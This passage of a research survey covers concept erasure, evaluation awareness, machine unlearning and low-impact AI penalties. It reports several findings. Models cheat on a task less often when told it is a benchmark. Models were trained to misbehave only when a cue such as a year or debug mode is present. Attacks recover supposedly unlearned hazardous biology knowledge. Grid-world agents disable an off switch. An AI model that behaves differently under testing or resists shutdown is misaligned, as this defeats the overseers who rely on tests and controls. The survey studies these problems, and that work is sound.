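so it gains by doing its task well and by making the probe fail. The number λ sets how much the probe's failure is worth. In a version called RLACE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes, the probe is linear, meaning that it bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Adversarial training gives no general guarantee that the trait is gone. The final representation may defeat the probe it was trained against but not a new or more powerful one.

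LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces this contest with a formula. It makes the covariance between the trait and every number in the representation zero, while changing the representation as little as possible. If X is the representation and the trait Z is known for each person, the formula in *LEACE* (2023) is

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z]),

where Σ_XZ contains the covariances between X and Z, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is an inverse of the variance of Z. For a trait with two values, the formula moves each group so that both have the same average. If two equally large groups average 3 and 5 on some internal number, everyone in the first group moves up by 1 and everyone in the second moves down by 1.

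The more common version can be applied without knowing each new person's trait. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a trait with two values, this version removes at most one direction from the representation, which is a small edit.

LEACE guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can do better than giving everyone the same odds, as long as we score it with a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimizes. The data can still contain a lot of information about what was removed. Suppose an internal number is always 0 for group B, and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for group A. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and logistic regression learns nothing from the number. But squaring the number reveals the group every time, and even the rule "guess A if the number is above one half" is right 75% of the time if the groups are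 equally large.

A probe's failure therefore shows only that this kind of probe, trained as it was, couldn't detect the trait. The later layers of a language model aren't linear, so the model may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

A trait can also be hidden in the whole population but visible among similar people. Say an internal number is 1 for qualified women and unqualified men, and −1 for everyone else. If half of each gender is qualified, women and men have the same average, so LEACE again changes nothing. Among qualified applicants, however, the number reveals gender exactly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also considers a stricter condition, applied separately to each value of the task label (here, qualified or unqualified). Another method, SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's guarantee but also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label, so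 that erasing gender does less damage to information about qualifications.

Xu and Strohmer aim for a stronger guarantee by penalizing the mutual information between the released output S and the trait. If the mutual information reaches zero, no probe can recover any information about the trait from S alone, and no decision computed from S alone can depend on the trait. They prove that a small but positive amount still limits leakage with high probability. But developers have to estimate mutual information from data, and the estimate can be wrong, as it was in Cundy and Ermon's particle experiment.

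Xu and Strohmer derive a solution for complete independence under certain conditions. It gives the groups the same whole distribution, while LEACE gives them only the same average. For a single test score, people at the same percentile of their own group get the same result. The system has to know each person's group to calculate that percentile, so the strongest statistical guarantee requires an input that a rule about inputs would forbid. Someone may also be able to recover the trait by combining S with other information.

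### Behaving the same in tests and in use

Developers face a similar problem with a fact about the model's own situation, namely whether it is in a safety test. If a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" to mean behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic asks for the same consistency in its constitution for its Claude models. In information-flow terms, the source is whether the interaction is a test, and the sink is the model's behavior.

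Current models often suspect that they are in a test even when developers don't tell them. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

That figure measures how often the model considers the possibility, but not how much this affects its behavior. cheema criticizes Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 for leaving this effect out. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, but cheema found little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed or in which direction.

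To measure a fact's influence, a researcher can change whether the model is told it and keep everything else the same, as in the résumé experiments. peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) took a task on which Claude models sometimes cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rates for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a few days' work and this comparison used a single task. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of believing that the task is a test, because the model may already have suspected that without the line, and the line also told it what the benchmark measures.

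Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried to remove this kind of dependence inside the model. The paper begins with a limit on how much behavior can differ. Let Z be everything the model sees in an interaction, and let R record whether it is a test. If harm ranges from 0 to B, then

|average harm in tests − average harm in use| ≤ B · √(2 · I(Z;R)),

with information measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The paper allows the harm from an action to depend on R, but the limit holds only if the same action is equally harmful in both settings. An action that is harmless in a test and harmful in use would break it even if the model behaved identically.

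The limit is also strict. Suppose tests and real use are equally common, and developers want to guarantee that the rate of some bad behavior differs between the two by at most 10 percentage points. The interaction can then contain only about 0.007 bits of information about whether it is a test, which is how much a model would have if it could guess correctly 55% of the time.

Santos-Grueiro trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to show an unwanted behavior only when a particular cue was present. The cues stood in for the difference between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro then used adversarial training to try to hide the cue from a probe that read the model's last layer, gradually increasing the strength of the training from 0 to 1.

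| Unwanted behavior | Cue | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | The user's persona | Stopped only near full strength, although the probe had failed by about 0.5 | Stopped at about 0.38 while the probe still worked, then returned |
| Writing insecure code | The year | Never stopped, and the probe kept working | Stopped from about 0.56 to 0.75, then returned |
| Revealing a memorized secret | Debug mode | Stopped at about 0.83, when the probe also failed | Stopped from about 0.44 to 0.63, returned, then stopped again |

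In the first Qwen result, the model still responded to the cue after the probe could no longer find it, so a failed probe doesn't establish that the influence is gone. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information either, because in the Llama result beside it, the behavior stopped although the probe could still find the cue.

These experiments are small. Santos-Grueiro measured each behavior with a fixed prompt, so the rates jump between 0% and 100%, and some of the changes may come from the instability of adversarial training. The cues were also much simpler than the differences between a real test and real use. Santos-Grueiro presents the method as a way to make such behavior harder to learn, not as a guarantee against it.

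### What deletion settles

If an employer removes every copy of a name from an application, changing that name can no longer change the model's answer. The Japanese study suggests that telling a model to ignore the name is a poor substitute for removing it. But anything else that carries the same information, including the wording that Keita and colleagues varied, can still affect the answer.

It is still unclear how much bias would remain if employers deleted names from real applications. Keita and colleagues included other signs of gender but never removed the name. Hoffstedde and colleagues did remove it, but their pairs did not differ in any other sign of gender. A researcher could test this by deleting the names from real résumés by men and women and comparing the scores. But those résumés would also differ in experience and qualifications, so the researcher would have to decide which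 of these differences a fair decision may depend on.

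## Can a trained model be made not to know something?

An employer can delete a name from a résumé before a model reads it. Removing something a model has already learned is harder, because training mixes the effects of all its examples in the same parameters, and each adjustment depends on the ones before it. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, but a company may already have trained a model on it. Machine unlearning tries to change such a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

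### Deleting records

Retraining the model without the deleted record would certainly work, so Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, use retraining as their standard. Let A be the training procedure, d the record to delete, D the rest of the data and U the unlearning procedure. U achieves exact unlearning if, for every set of models T,

P(U(A(D ∪ {d}), d) ∈ T) = P(A(D) ∈ T).

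The definition compares probabilities because training is random. Two runs on the same data usually produce different parameters, so there is no single model that the company would have had without d.

Exact unlearning is noninterference applied to training data. The deleted record is the secret, and the final model is what the observer sees. Since d doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the chance of getting any particular model is the same whatever d contained. Exact unlearning is also slightly stricter than noninterference. A company that replaced its model with a blank one after every deletion request would satisfy noninterference but not exact unlearning, because retraining would not have produced a blank model.

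The guarantee covers only the new model. Someone who kept a copy of the old model can compare the two, and *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that reconstruct deleted data this way. The guarantee also covers only the deleted record itself. If a colleague's email quotes that record, the quotation is still in D, and even a retrained model may learn it.

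Approximate unlearning allows a small difference from retraining:

P(U(A(D ∪ {d}), d) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D) ∈ T) + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both 0, this is exact unlearning. The formula has the same form as differential privacy, which limits the influence of every record from the start. A differentially private model therefore meets the approximate definition for any one record before anybody has done anything to it. By this standard, VaultGemma has already unlearned each of its training sequences, with ε = 2.

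Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as unlearning, because the deleted record still has some influence. Exact unlearning removes that influence completely, but only for the deleted records, so the model can still learn from the rest. Other researchers estimate how deleting a record would have changed the model, make that change, and add noise to hide the remaining error. Bourtoule and colleagues thought this method worked for simple models such as linear regression but not for neural networks in general.

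### Retraining in shards

Their own method, SISA, makes exact unlearning cheaper by limiting in advance how far each record's influence can spread:

1. The company divides its data into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
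4. The models answer each query by majority vote.
5. To delete a record, the company goes back to the copy saved just before that record's slice and retrains from there without it.

The proof is simple because the models for the other shards were never trained on the record. The voting rule has to be fixed in advance, since if it were learned from the training data, the record's influence might have to be removed from it too.

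With 20 shards, a single deletion affects only a twentieth of the data, but the savings shrink as requests accumulate. Eight random deletions affect between six and seven of the 20 shards on average, and the company has to retrain all of those. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. Their method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for eight deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

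The method did much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 categories. It was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions. Accuracy fell by about 19 points because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the company then can't use the shards to delete anything from that earlier data.

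### Deleting a fact or a skill

Developers often want to remove knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, rather than a particular record. The definition of exact unlearning doesn't cover this, because it requires a list of records to leave out. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a fact or skill may come from records that nobody can identify.

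GPT-2 learned some basic French although its developers trained it on English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trace this to occasional French phrases in the English text. To make the model forget French by deleting training data, the developers would have had to find all those phrases.

A model can also work out a missing fact from other facts it knows. If it no longer knows a woman's age but still knows her date of birth, it can calculate her age. Deleting her date of birth as well may not help if the model knows when she started school.

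Harmful knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge. How a virus enters a cell matters to someone designing a vaccine and to someone designing a weapon. Developers have to decide how much virology the model should keep, and they can't find the answer by retraining.

In practice, most methods adjust the finished model to minimize something like

λ₁ · (forgetting loss) + λ₂ · (retention loss).

The forgetting loss is high when the model still does well on examples of the unwanted knowledge, and the retention loss is high when it does badly on other examples. One method, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to unwanted topics towards a random pattern. Another, SimNPO, trains the model to give the unwanted answers a low probability. Both losses can be low if the model has only learned not to give an answer it still has. Xu and colleagues note that a refusal doesn't show that the information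 is gone.

### How often the knowledge comes back

The cleanest way to test for removal is with invented facts. The TOFU benchmark contains questions about 200 fictitious authors, so a model can know the answers only if it was trained on them. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on all 200, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. A standard measure compares the result with a model that was never trained on those two authors. On a scale where 1 is best, one of the methods, SimNPO, scored 0.999.

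That measure uses ordinary questions. When another model rephrased the 40 questions adversarially, 72.8% to 84.3% of responses revealed the supposedly forgotten information, depending on the method. The rate before unlearning was 87.5%, so unlearning had made little difference. When the researchers translated the questions into seven other languages, only about 3% of the answers leaked anything, so a developer who ran only that test would have been falsely reassured.

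These rates are rough because an automated judge decided what counted as a leak, and a human agreed with it in only seven of ten sampled cases. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. A model that had never been trained on the two authors might therefore also score above zero, so its score would be a better baseline than 0%.

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, compared direct questions with an automated search for prompts that bring the answer back. On 400 TOFU questions, models treated with seven methods revealed at most 4.75% of the answers when asked directly and between 8.25% and 60% under the search. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to weapons, six methods had reduced accuracy to between 21% and 32%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The search raised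 it to between 31% and 93%.

The search had access to the correct answers and could try thousands of prompts per question. Some of its successes, especially on multiple-choice questions, may have come from steering the model towards the right option, which can work even if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But this can't easily explain why the rates differ so much between methods, since the search had the same advantages against all of them.

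A method's ranking also depends on the test. SimNPO did worst of the seven methods on the TOFU questions, with 60% recovered, but was among the best on the biology questions, with 33%. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, then used stronger attacks on the full set of biology questions and raised a similar model's accuracy after SimNPO to 60%, compared with the original model's 69%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, about four fifths of the lost knowledge came back.

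*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that further training on harmless data can restore what a model seemed to have forgotten, even without an attacker. A developer who makes a model unlearn something and then updates it for another purpose would have to test it again.

### Damage to other knowledge

Diamant and colleagues also measured what else the models lost. Developers usually check this with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, but few of its questions are close to the removed topic. The researchers therefore wrote 100 safe questions on closely related biology and 100 on closely related computer security. The table shows some of the biology results for two open models. Guessing would score about 25% on all these tests.

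| Model and method | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, strongest attack | MMLU | School and college biology | Closely related safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69% | n/a | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 42% | 29% |
| Llama, RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| Zephyr, original | 66% | n/a | 59% | 72% | 98% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32% | 36% | 58% | 69% | 47% |

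RMU resisted the attacks best on both models. On Zephyr, MMLU fell by only 1 point and school biology by 3, so the removal would have looked precise on the usual checks, but accuracy on the closely related questions fell by 51 points. On Llama, accuracy on those questions fell to chance, and RMU also seriously damaged the model's general knowledge. Dangerous biology is easier to keep out of a model that has also lost related biology.

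With 100 questions, chance could account for an error of around 10 points but not 51. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and no human expert checked the biology set. If some of these questions depend on the same facts as the hazardous ones, the model was supposed to get them wrong. An expert checked the computer security questions, and the pattern was similar. A method called ELM lowered Llama's score by 6 points on MMLU and by 59 points on the closely related questions.

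Unlearning can even damage knowledge of things that seem unrelated. Li and colleagues made two models forget one set of people, things or concepts, then tested them on others whose internal representations overlapped with that set. The models' scores on these others fell by an average of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers instead removed the same number of randomly chosen items, the scores fell by only 0.052. The largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.28, was in Llama's knowledge of demographic groups.

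A company could therefore carry out legitimate deletion requests correctly and still make its model wrong about something else, and someone could deliberately choose requests that cause this. The damage is also hard to repair without bringing back what was deleted. In one test, Li and colleagues restored most of the damaged knowledge, but almost half of the deleted knowledge also came back.

### Leaving the data out

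If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, developers can try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

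The filtered models did much worse on hazardous biology questions and about as well as before on other subjects. They were also resistant to relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected by existing methods could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly broke the other protections but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

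Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases about medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power to about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

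Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a much less reassuring figure in *DETER*. Their filtered billion-parameter model needed further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a short book, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU after filtering needed about 150,000.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 300 million tokens in the earlier study. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted text. A model may well pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it learns enough medicine to pass an exam. The studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes, so neither figure is a general estimate of how long the effect of filtering lasts.

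Glarou and Jaggi then added one training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Its general ability hardly changed, but it did somewhat worse on biology questions. Relearning was slower but still took little training, since 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model originally trained on.

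Filtering has to happen before training, so it doesn't help a person who asks for deletion afterwards. It also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the models trained on filtered data did well on hazardous questions.

### Keeping data in separable parts

A company might want a coding assistant to learn from all its projects, even though each engineer is allowed to see only a few of them. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) applies noninterference to such cases, requiring that data a user isn't allowed to see must not affect the probability of any answer the user gets.

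One design starts with a model trained on public data and adds a small set of parameters, called an expert, for each security domain, such as a project. Only that domain's data affects its expert. When a user sends a query, the system chooses the most relevant experts from those the user may access and combines their answers.

The choice of experts must not leak information either. If the system learned to choose experts by training on all the data, its choices among the permitted ones could still reflect the contents of forbidden projects. Tiwari and colleagues therefore compare the query only with the domains the user may access, and use only the permitted experts to calculate the weights for combining answers.

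The experiments used 50 Reddit forums and treated each as a domain. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was on average 11.5% lower than the public model's for users with access to one forum, and 38% lower for users with access to all 50. It was 48% lower for an ordinary model trained on everything, but that model could leak text from any forum to any user. Answers took at most 1.9% longer, provided that three experts ran at the same time on separate processors.

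A company can delete a whole domain exactly by deleting the expert trained on it, but to delete one record it has to retrain that expert. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that a separate expert for each of millions of users could be far too expensive, and suggest differential privacy for that case. For future work, they propose a weaker rule that would limit the influence of forbidden domains in the same way.

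Retrieval keeps restricted data out of the parameters. The documents stay in a database. For each query, the system looks up relevant documents and adds to the prompt only those the user may read. The company can use the same access rules it already uses for its files. However, longer prompts cost more, and Tiwari and colleagues expect training to work better when a model has to absorb a large amount of material or adopt a new style.

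| Approach | What designers can prove | What they can only test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, in full or in shards | Deleted records have no influence on the new model | Whether the model still knows what the records said | Computing power, or lower accuracy with shards |
| Adjusting a model to lose a fact or skill | Usually nothing | Whether the knowledge is gone | Damage to related knowledge |
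| Filtering before training | Removed text has no direct influence | Whether the model lacks the knowledge, and how easily it can relearn it | Loss of some harmless text, and retraining if the filter missed something |
| One expert per domain | Forbidden domains have no influence on a user's answers | How useful the answers are | Several experts per query, and weaker predictions than a model trained on everything |
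| Retrieval under access rules | Documents that the system withholds have no influence on the answer | How well the model uses the documents it receives | Longer prompts |

The proofs concern records, documents and domains, because a designer can list those and keep them apart. If a secret appears both in a forbidden project and in one that the engineer may read, the assistant can reveal it without breaking the rule. The proof for retrieval also assumes that the access rules cover every copy. Xu and colleagues warn that information deleted from a database can survive in search indexes, caches and an agent's long-term memory, from which a model can recover it after unlearning it.

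O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining filtering with retrieval. A company that runs its own model could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, keep that material in a database, and let the model retrieve it only for trusted researchers. The model's ability to use information in its prompt would then be an advantage. The approach wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download, because users could supply the missing documents themselves.

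## Does limiting information limit what an AI does to the world?

A model without dangerous knowledge can still do damage, so some researchers have tried to limit the flow in the other direction, from the AI to the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, 2015) propose that an AI has low impact if the future looks much the same whether or not the AI was ever on. Here the source is whether the AI was on, the sink is the later state of the world, and low impact means that little information flows from source to sink.

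They hoped this would make even a careless goal safe. An AI with no goal except to filter spam might shut down the internet, but the future would look very different if it did. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is its success at the task, R is its impact and μ is the price of impact. They put an upper limit on u and make it easy to get close to that limit, so that the AI can't gain enough from the task to justify a huge impact.

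### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein make the comparison precise by imagining that the AI's activation signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X mean that the signal gets through and ¬X that it doesn't. R measures how much the probabilities of possible futures given X differ from those given ¬X.

Mutual information between X and the future would not work here, because the signal almost always gets through. If the gas blocks it one time in a million, X carries only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty, so even an AI that conquered the Earth could reveal no more than that about X on average. Conditional probabilities avoid this problem.

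Anything an AI does will move some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore tiny differences. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the list of their values, the penalty is

R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|,

where the maximum is over all possible lists v. The variables don't have to matter in themselves. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. Designers have to leave out variables tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use.

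Taking the maximum can miss large changes when there are so many variables. Suppose that without the AI, the world is equally likely to end up with any of a trillion lists, and that with the AI, it is equally likely to end up with any of a trillion different ones. No list's probability changes by more than one in a trillion, so R is almost zero even though none of the original lists can still occur. Adding up the differences would fix this, and the paper allows for "softer" versions of the maximum.

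Because R compares probabilities, it can leave out large effects that nobody could foresee. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and that vote wins her the election. Before breakfast, Alice's chances were about the same with or without the AI, so R stays small. This seems right, since many small events could have decided such an election. But an AI that could predict the effect of the apricots would have to count that effect.

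Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how important it is to know that the AI was on. They take a large set of utility functions, meant to cover everything people might care about, and compare each function's expected value after learning that the AI was on (X) with its expected value after learning that it was not (¬X). R is the largest difference across all the functions and all selections of other facts about the world that might also be known.

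Another of the paper's definitions measures impact by how easy it is to detect. If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, their impact was probably very low. For an AI, suppose an ideal observer examines a growing random sample of the world 50 years later to determine whether the AI was on or off. Let ρ be the fraction of the world the observer needs before the evidence favors one answer by a factor of ten. If the AI has rebuilt the world, a small sample is enough, so ρ is small. The paper's formula sets the penalty R equal to ρ, which would penalize an AI for being hard to detect. A designer would have to reverse it, for example by using 1 − ρ.

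### Letting a wanted effect through

People build an AI because they want it to have some effect. The simplest way to allow this is to start with a very high μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is dangerous. A designer might lower μ a million times without any result, and the next step might take the AI from doing nothing to causing a disaster. There may not even be a safe setting, because news that the AI had done anything could change economic policy or the development of AI.

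They prefer to exempt a specific effect from the penalty R, such as the effect of a message O that the AI sends. When the AI is off, a random process sends a message instead, so O is possible whether the AI is on (X) or off (¬X). R then compares the futures given X and O with the futures given ¬X and O. This restricts every route by which the AI could affect the world except the message, whereas a path-specific objective ignores one route and counts the rest. Because the message is exempt, the penalty doesn't protect against a dangerous one.

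The exemption can also cover a result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a year later the AI's owners announce whether that stock did best. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand. The penalty compares the futures in which the AI's pick did best with the futures in which a random pick happened to do best. The AI can therefore make success much more likely, but should otherwise leave the world as a lucky guess would have left it.

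Two AIs can have a large effect together while each has a low impact by its own calculation. For example, two AIs could aim a laser to deflect an asteroid, with one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each evaluates its choices only for the unlikely case in which the other is off. The laser would miss in that case, so giving the correct coordinate would change little. But both are actually on, so the laser hits. This method fails if the AIs can observe each other, because each would then have to act as if something it can see were not there.

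### Small information and large harm

The amount of evidence an AI leaves behind is a poor measure of the harm it does. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that an AI is equally likely to have been on or off. If the AI's only effect is to raise the chance of a nuclear war from 0 to 1%, learning whether there was a war gives the observer an average of about 0.005 bits of information about whether the AI was on. If the AI instead does something harmless that every newspaper reports, the observer gets 1 bit, the maximum. The observer would also get 1 bit if the AI were certain to start a war.

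Harm can also leave no evidence. The world today could look the same even if the forgotten Londoner was murdered. The version of R based on utility functions handles the war example better, because a function that gives war enough weight makes even a 1% risk count heavily. But someone then has to choose the functions, and low impact was meant to avoid spelling out what people value. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could choose them.

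A designer could instead limit what the AI observes, on the theory that an agent can't control what it can't see. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a result of this kind. Let W be the state of a system before a controller acts, W′ the state afterwards and A the action. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to specify the state. Then

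H(W) − H(W′) ≤ B + I(W;A),

where B is the largest reduction in uncertainty that any controller could achieve blind, from any starting distribution.

Suppose there are five switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and an agent can flip any of them. Flipping them blind leaves all 32 combinations equally likely, so B is 0. If the agent sees three switches, it can turn those three off, which removes 3 bits of uncertainty using 3 bits of observation. Now add a master switch that turns all five off. A blind agent can use it to remove all 5 bits of uncertainty, so B is 5 and the bound no longer restricts anything. If the switches run a hospital's equipment, the most harmful action is turning everything off, which requires no observation. The bound also doesn't depend on which final state the agent chooses. An agent that sees all five switches can leave everything off or everything on, and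 both remove 5 bits.

Observing one bit can also improve on a blind attempt from the same starting point by more than one bit. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a controller guesses a hidden string of five bits. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random string other than 00000. Suppose the hidden string is one of two equally likely strings. A controller that sees which one it is reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0. The best blind controller is wrong half the time and raises the uncertainty to about 3.5 bits. The theorem still holds because B also covers a blind controller that already knows the string at the start.

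Wentworth's *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* uses a different measure of control. An agent receives a random goal and acts to bring it about, and its control is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the goal. Wentworth conjectured that observing N more bits adds at most N bits of control, then found a counterexample. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender enters a 50-bit password. A sender who guesses the password can send about a billionth of a bit on average, so seeing those 50 bits first adds about a million bits of control. A small leak can therefore give an agent enormous power if it reveals a bank password or a launch code.

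*Do-Divergence* gives a guarantee that holds even in this case. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities P is from another set Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average evidence for P over Q that an observer gets when P is correct. Let P describe the outcomes of an agent's behavior, and let Q describe the outcomes of a blind version that takes each action as often as the agent does but without looking at the observations. The theorem is that KL(P‖Q) is at most the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations. If the blind version would cause a certain disaster one time in a million, an agent whose actions carry 1 bit about its observations can cause it at most about 7% of the time. With 20 bits, the agent could cause it every time.

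This limits how much an agent gains from observing something, but acting without that information may already be disastrous, as with the master switch or the demolition of a house when the agent knows nothing about its occupants.

### Measuring what remains possible

Later impact penalties measure what an agent could still do after its action. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) considered empowerment, the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state. Empowerment is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different states. But a penalty for losing empowerment would miss some damage. Suppose an agent can reliably reach any of four states, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If it destroys a vase but gains enough new options to still reach four states, its empowerment stays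 at 2 bits, even though it can no longer reach any state with the vase intact.

Their alternative, relative reachability, checks each state separately. Let reach(x, s) be 1 if the agent is already in state s when it starts from x, lower the longer it needs to get there, and 0 if it can't. (In a simpler version, every reachable state counts as 1.) If c is the current state and b is a baseline state, the penalty is

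average over all states s of max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0).

The agent now gets a penalty for losing access to states with the vase, and gaining access to others doesn't cancel it. Measuring only whether the agent can get back to b would not be enough, because breaking one vase would get the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases the penalty on goals instead of states. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue each of a set of other goals. If the designer has written the wrong goal, an agent that keeps many options open will often still be able to pursue the right one after a correction. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the penalty led to cautious but effective behavior in small grid games even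 when the other goals were random.

### Interference and offsetting

Both penalties need a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues show how a baseline can go wrong. In one of their grid games, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a target. In another, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent gets a reward for taking the vase off. The table shows typical results for relative reachability.

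| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes the sushi off the belt | The agent saves the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent leaves the sushi alone | The agent saves the vase |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent interferes with someone eating the sushi, because eating it is irreversible and the agent is also penalized for changes that other people cause. With the second baseline, the vase is expected to break, so the agent collects its reward and then undoes its good work to avoid further penalties. Agents without any penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, on a scale from 0 for the bad behavior to 1 for the best, so a badly designed penalty was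 worse than none.

The last baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. A vase put on the belt breaks only later, so computing the penalty also requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing afterward.

It also matters whether the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. With the second baseline, agents in a game with an off switch disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses. They left it alone when the penalty counted gains too, but such a penalty also discourages useful changes.

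### Open difficulties

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) lists problems that remain even with the best of these baselines. One is that doing nothing isn't always safe. If a self-driving car on a winding road would crash as soon as the agent stopped steering, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

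Sometimes an agent should undo its own effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the last baseline in the table, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The second baseline would give it a reason to close the door, but would also bring back the conveyor belt problem. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to separate the effects that are the purpose of a task from those that are only steps towards it.

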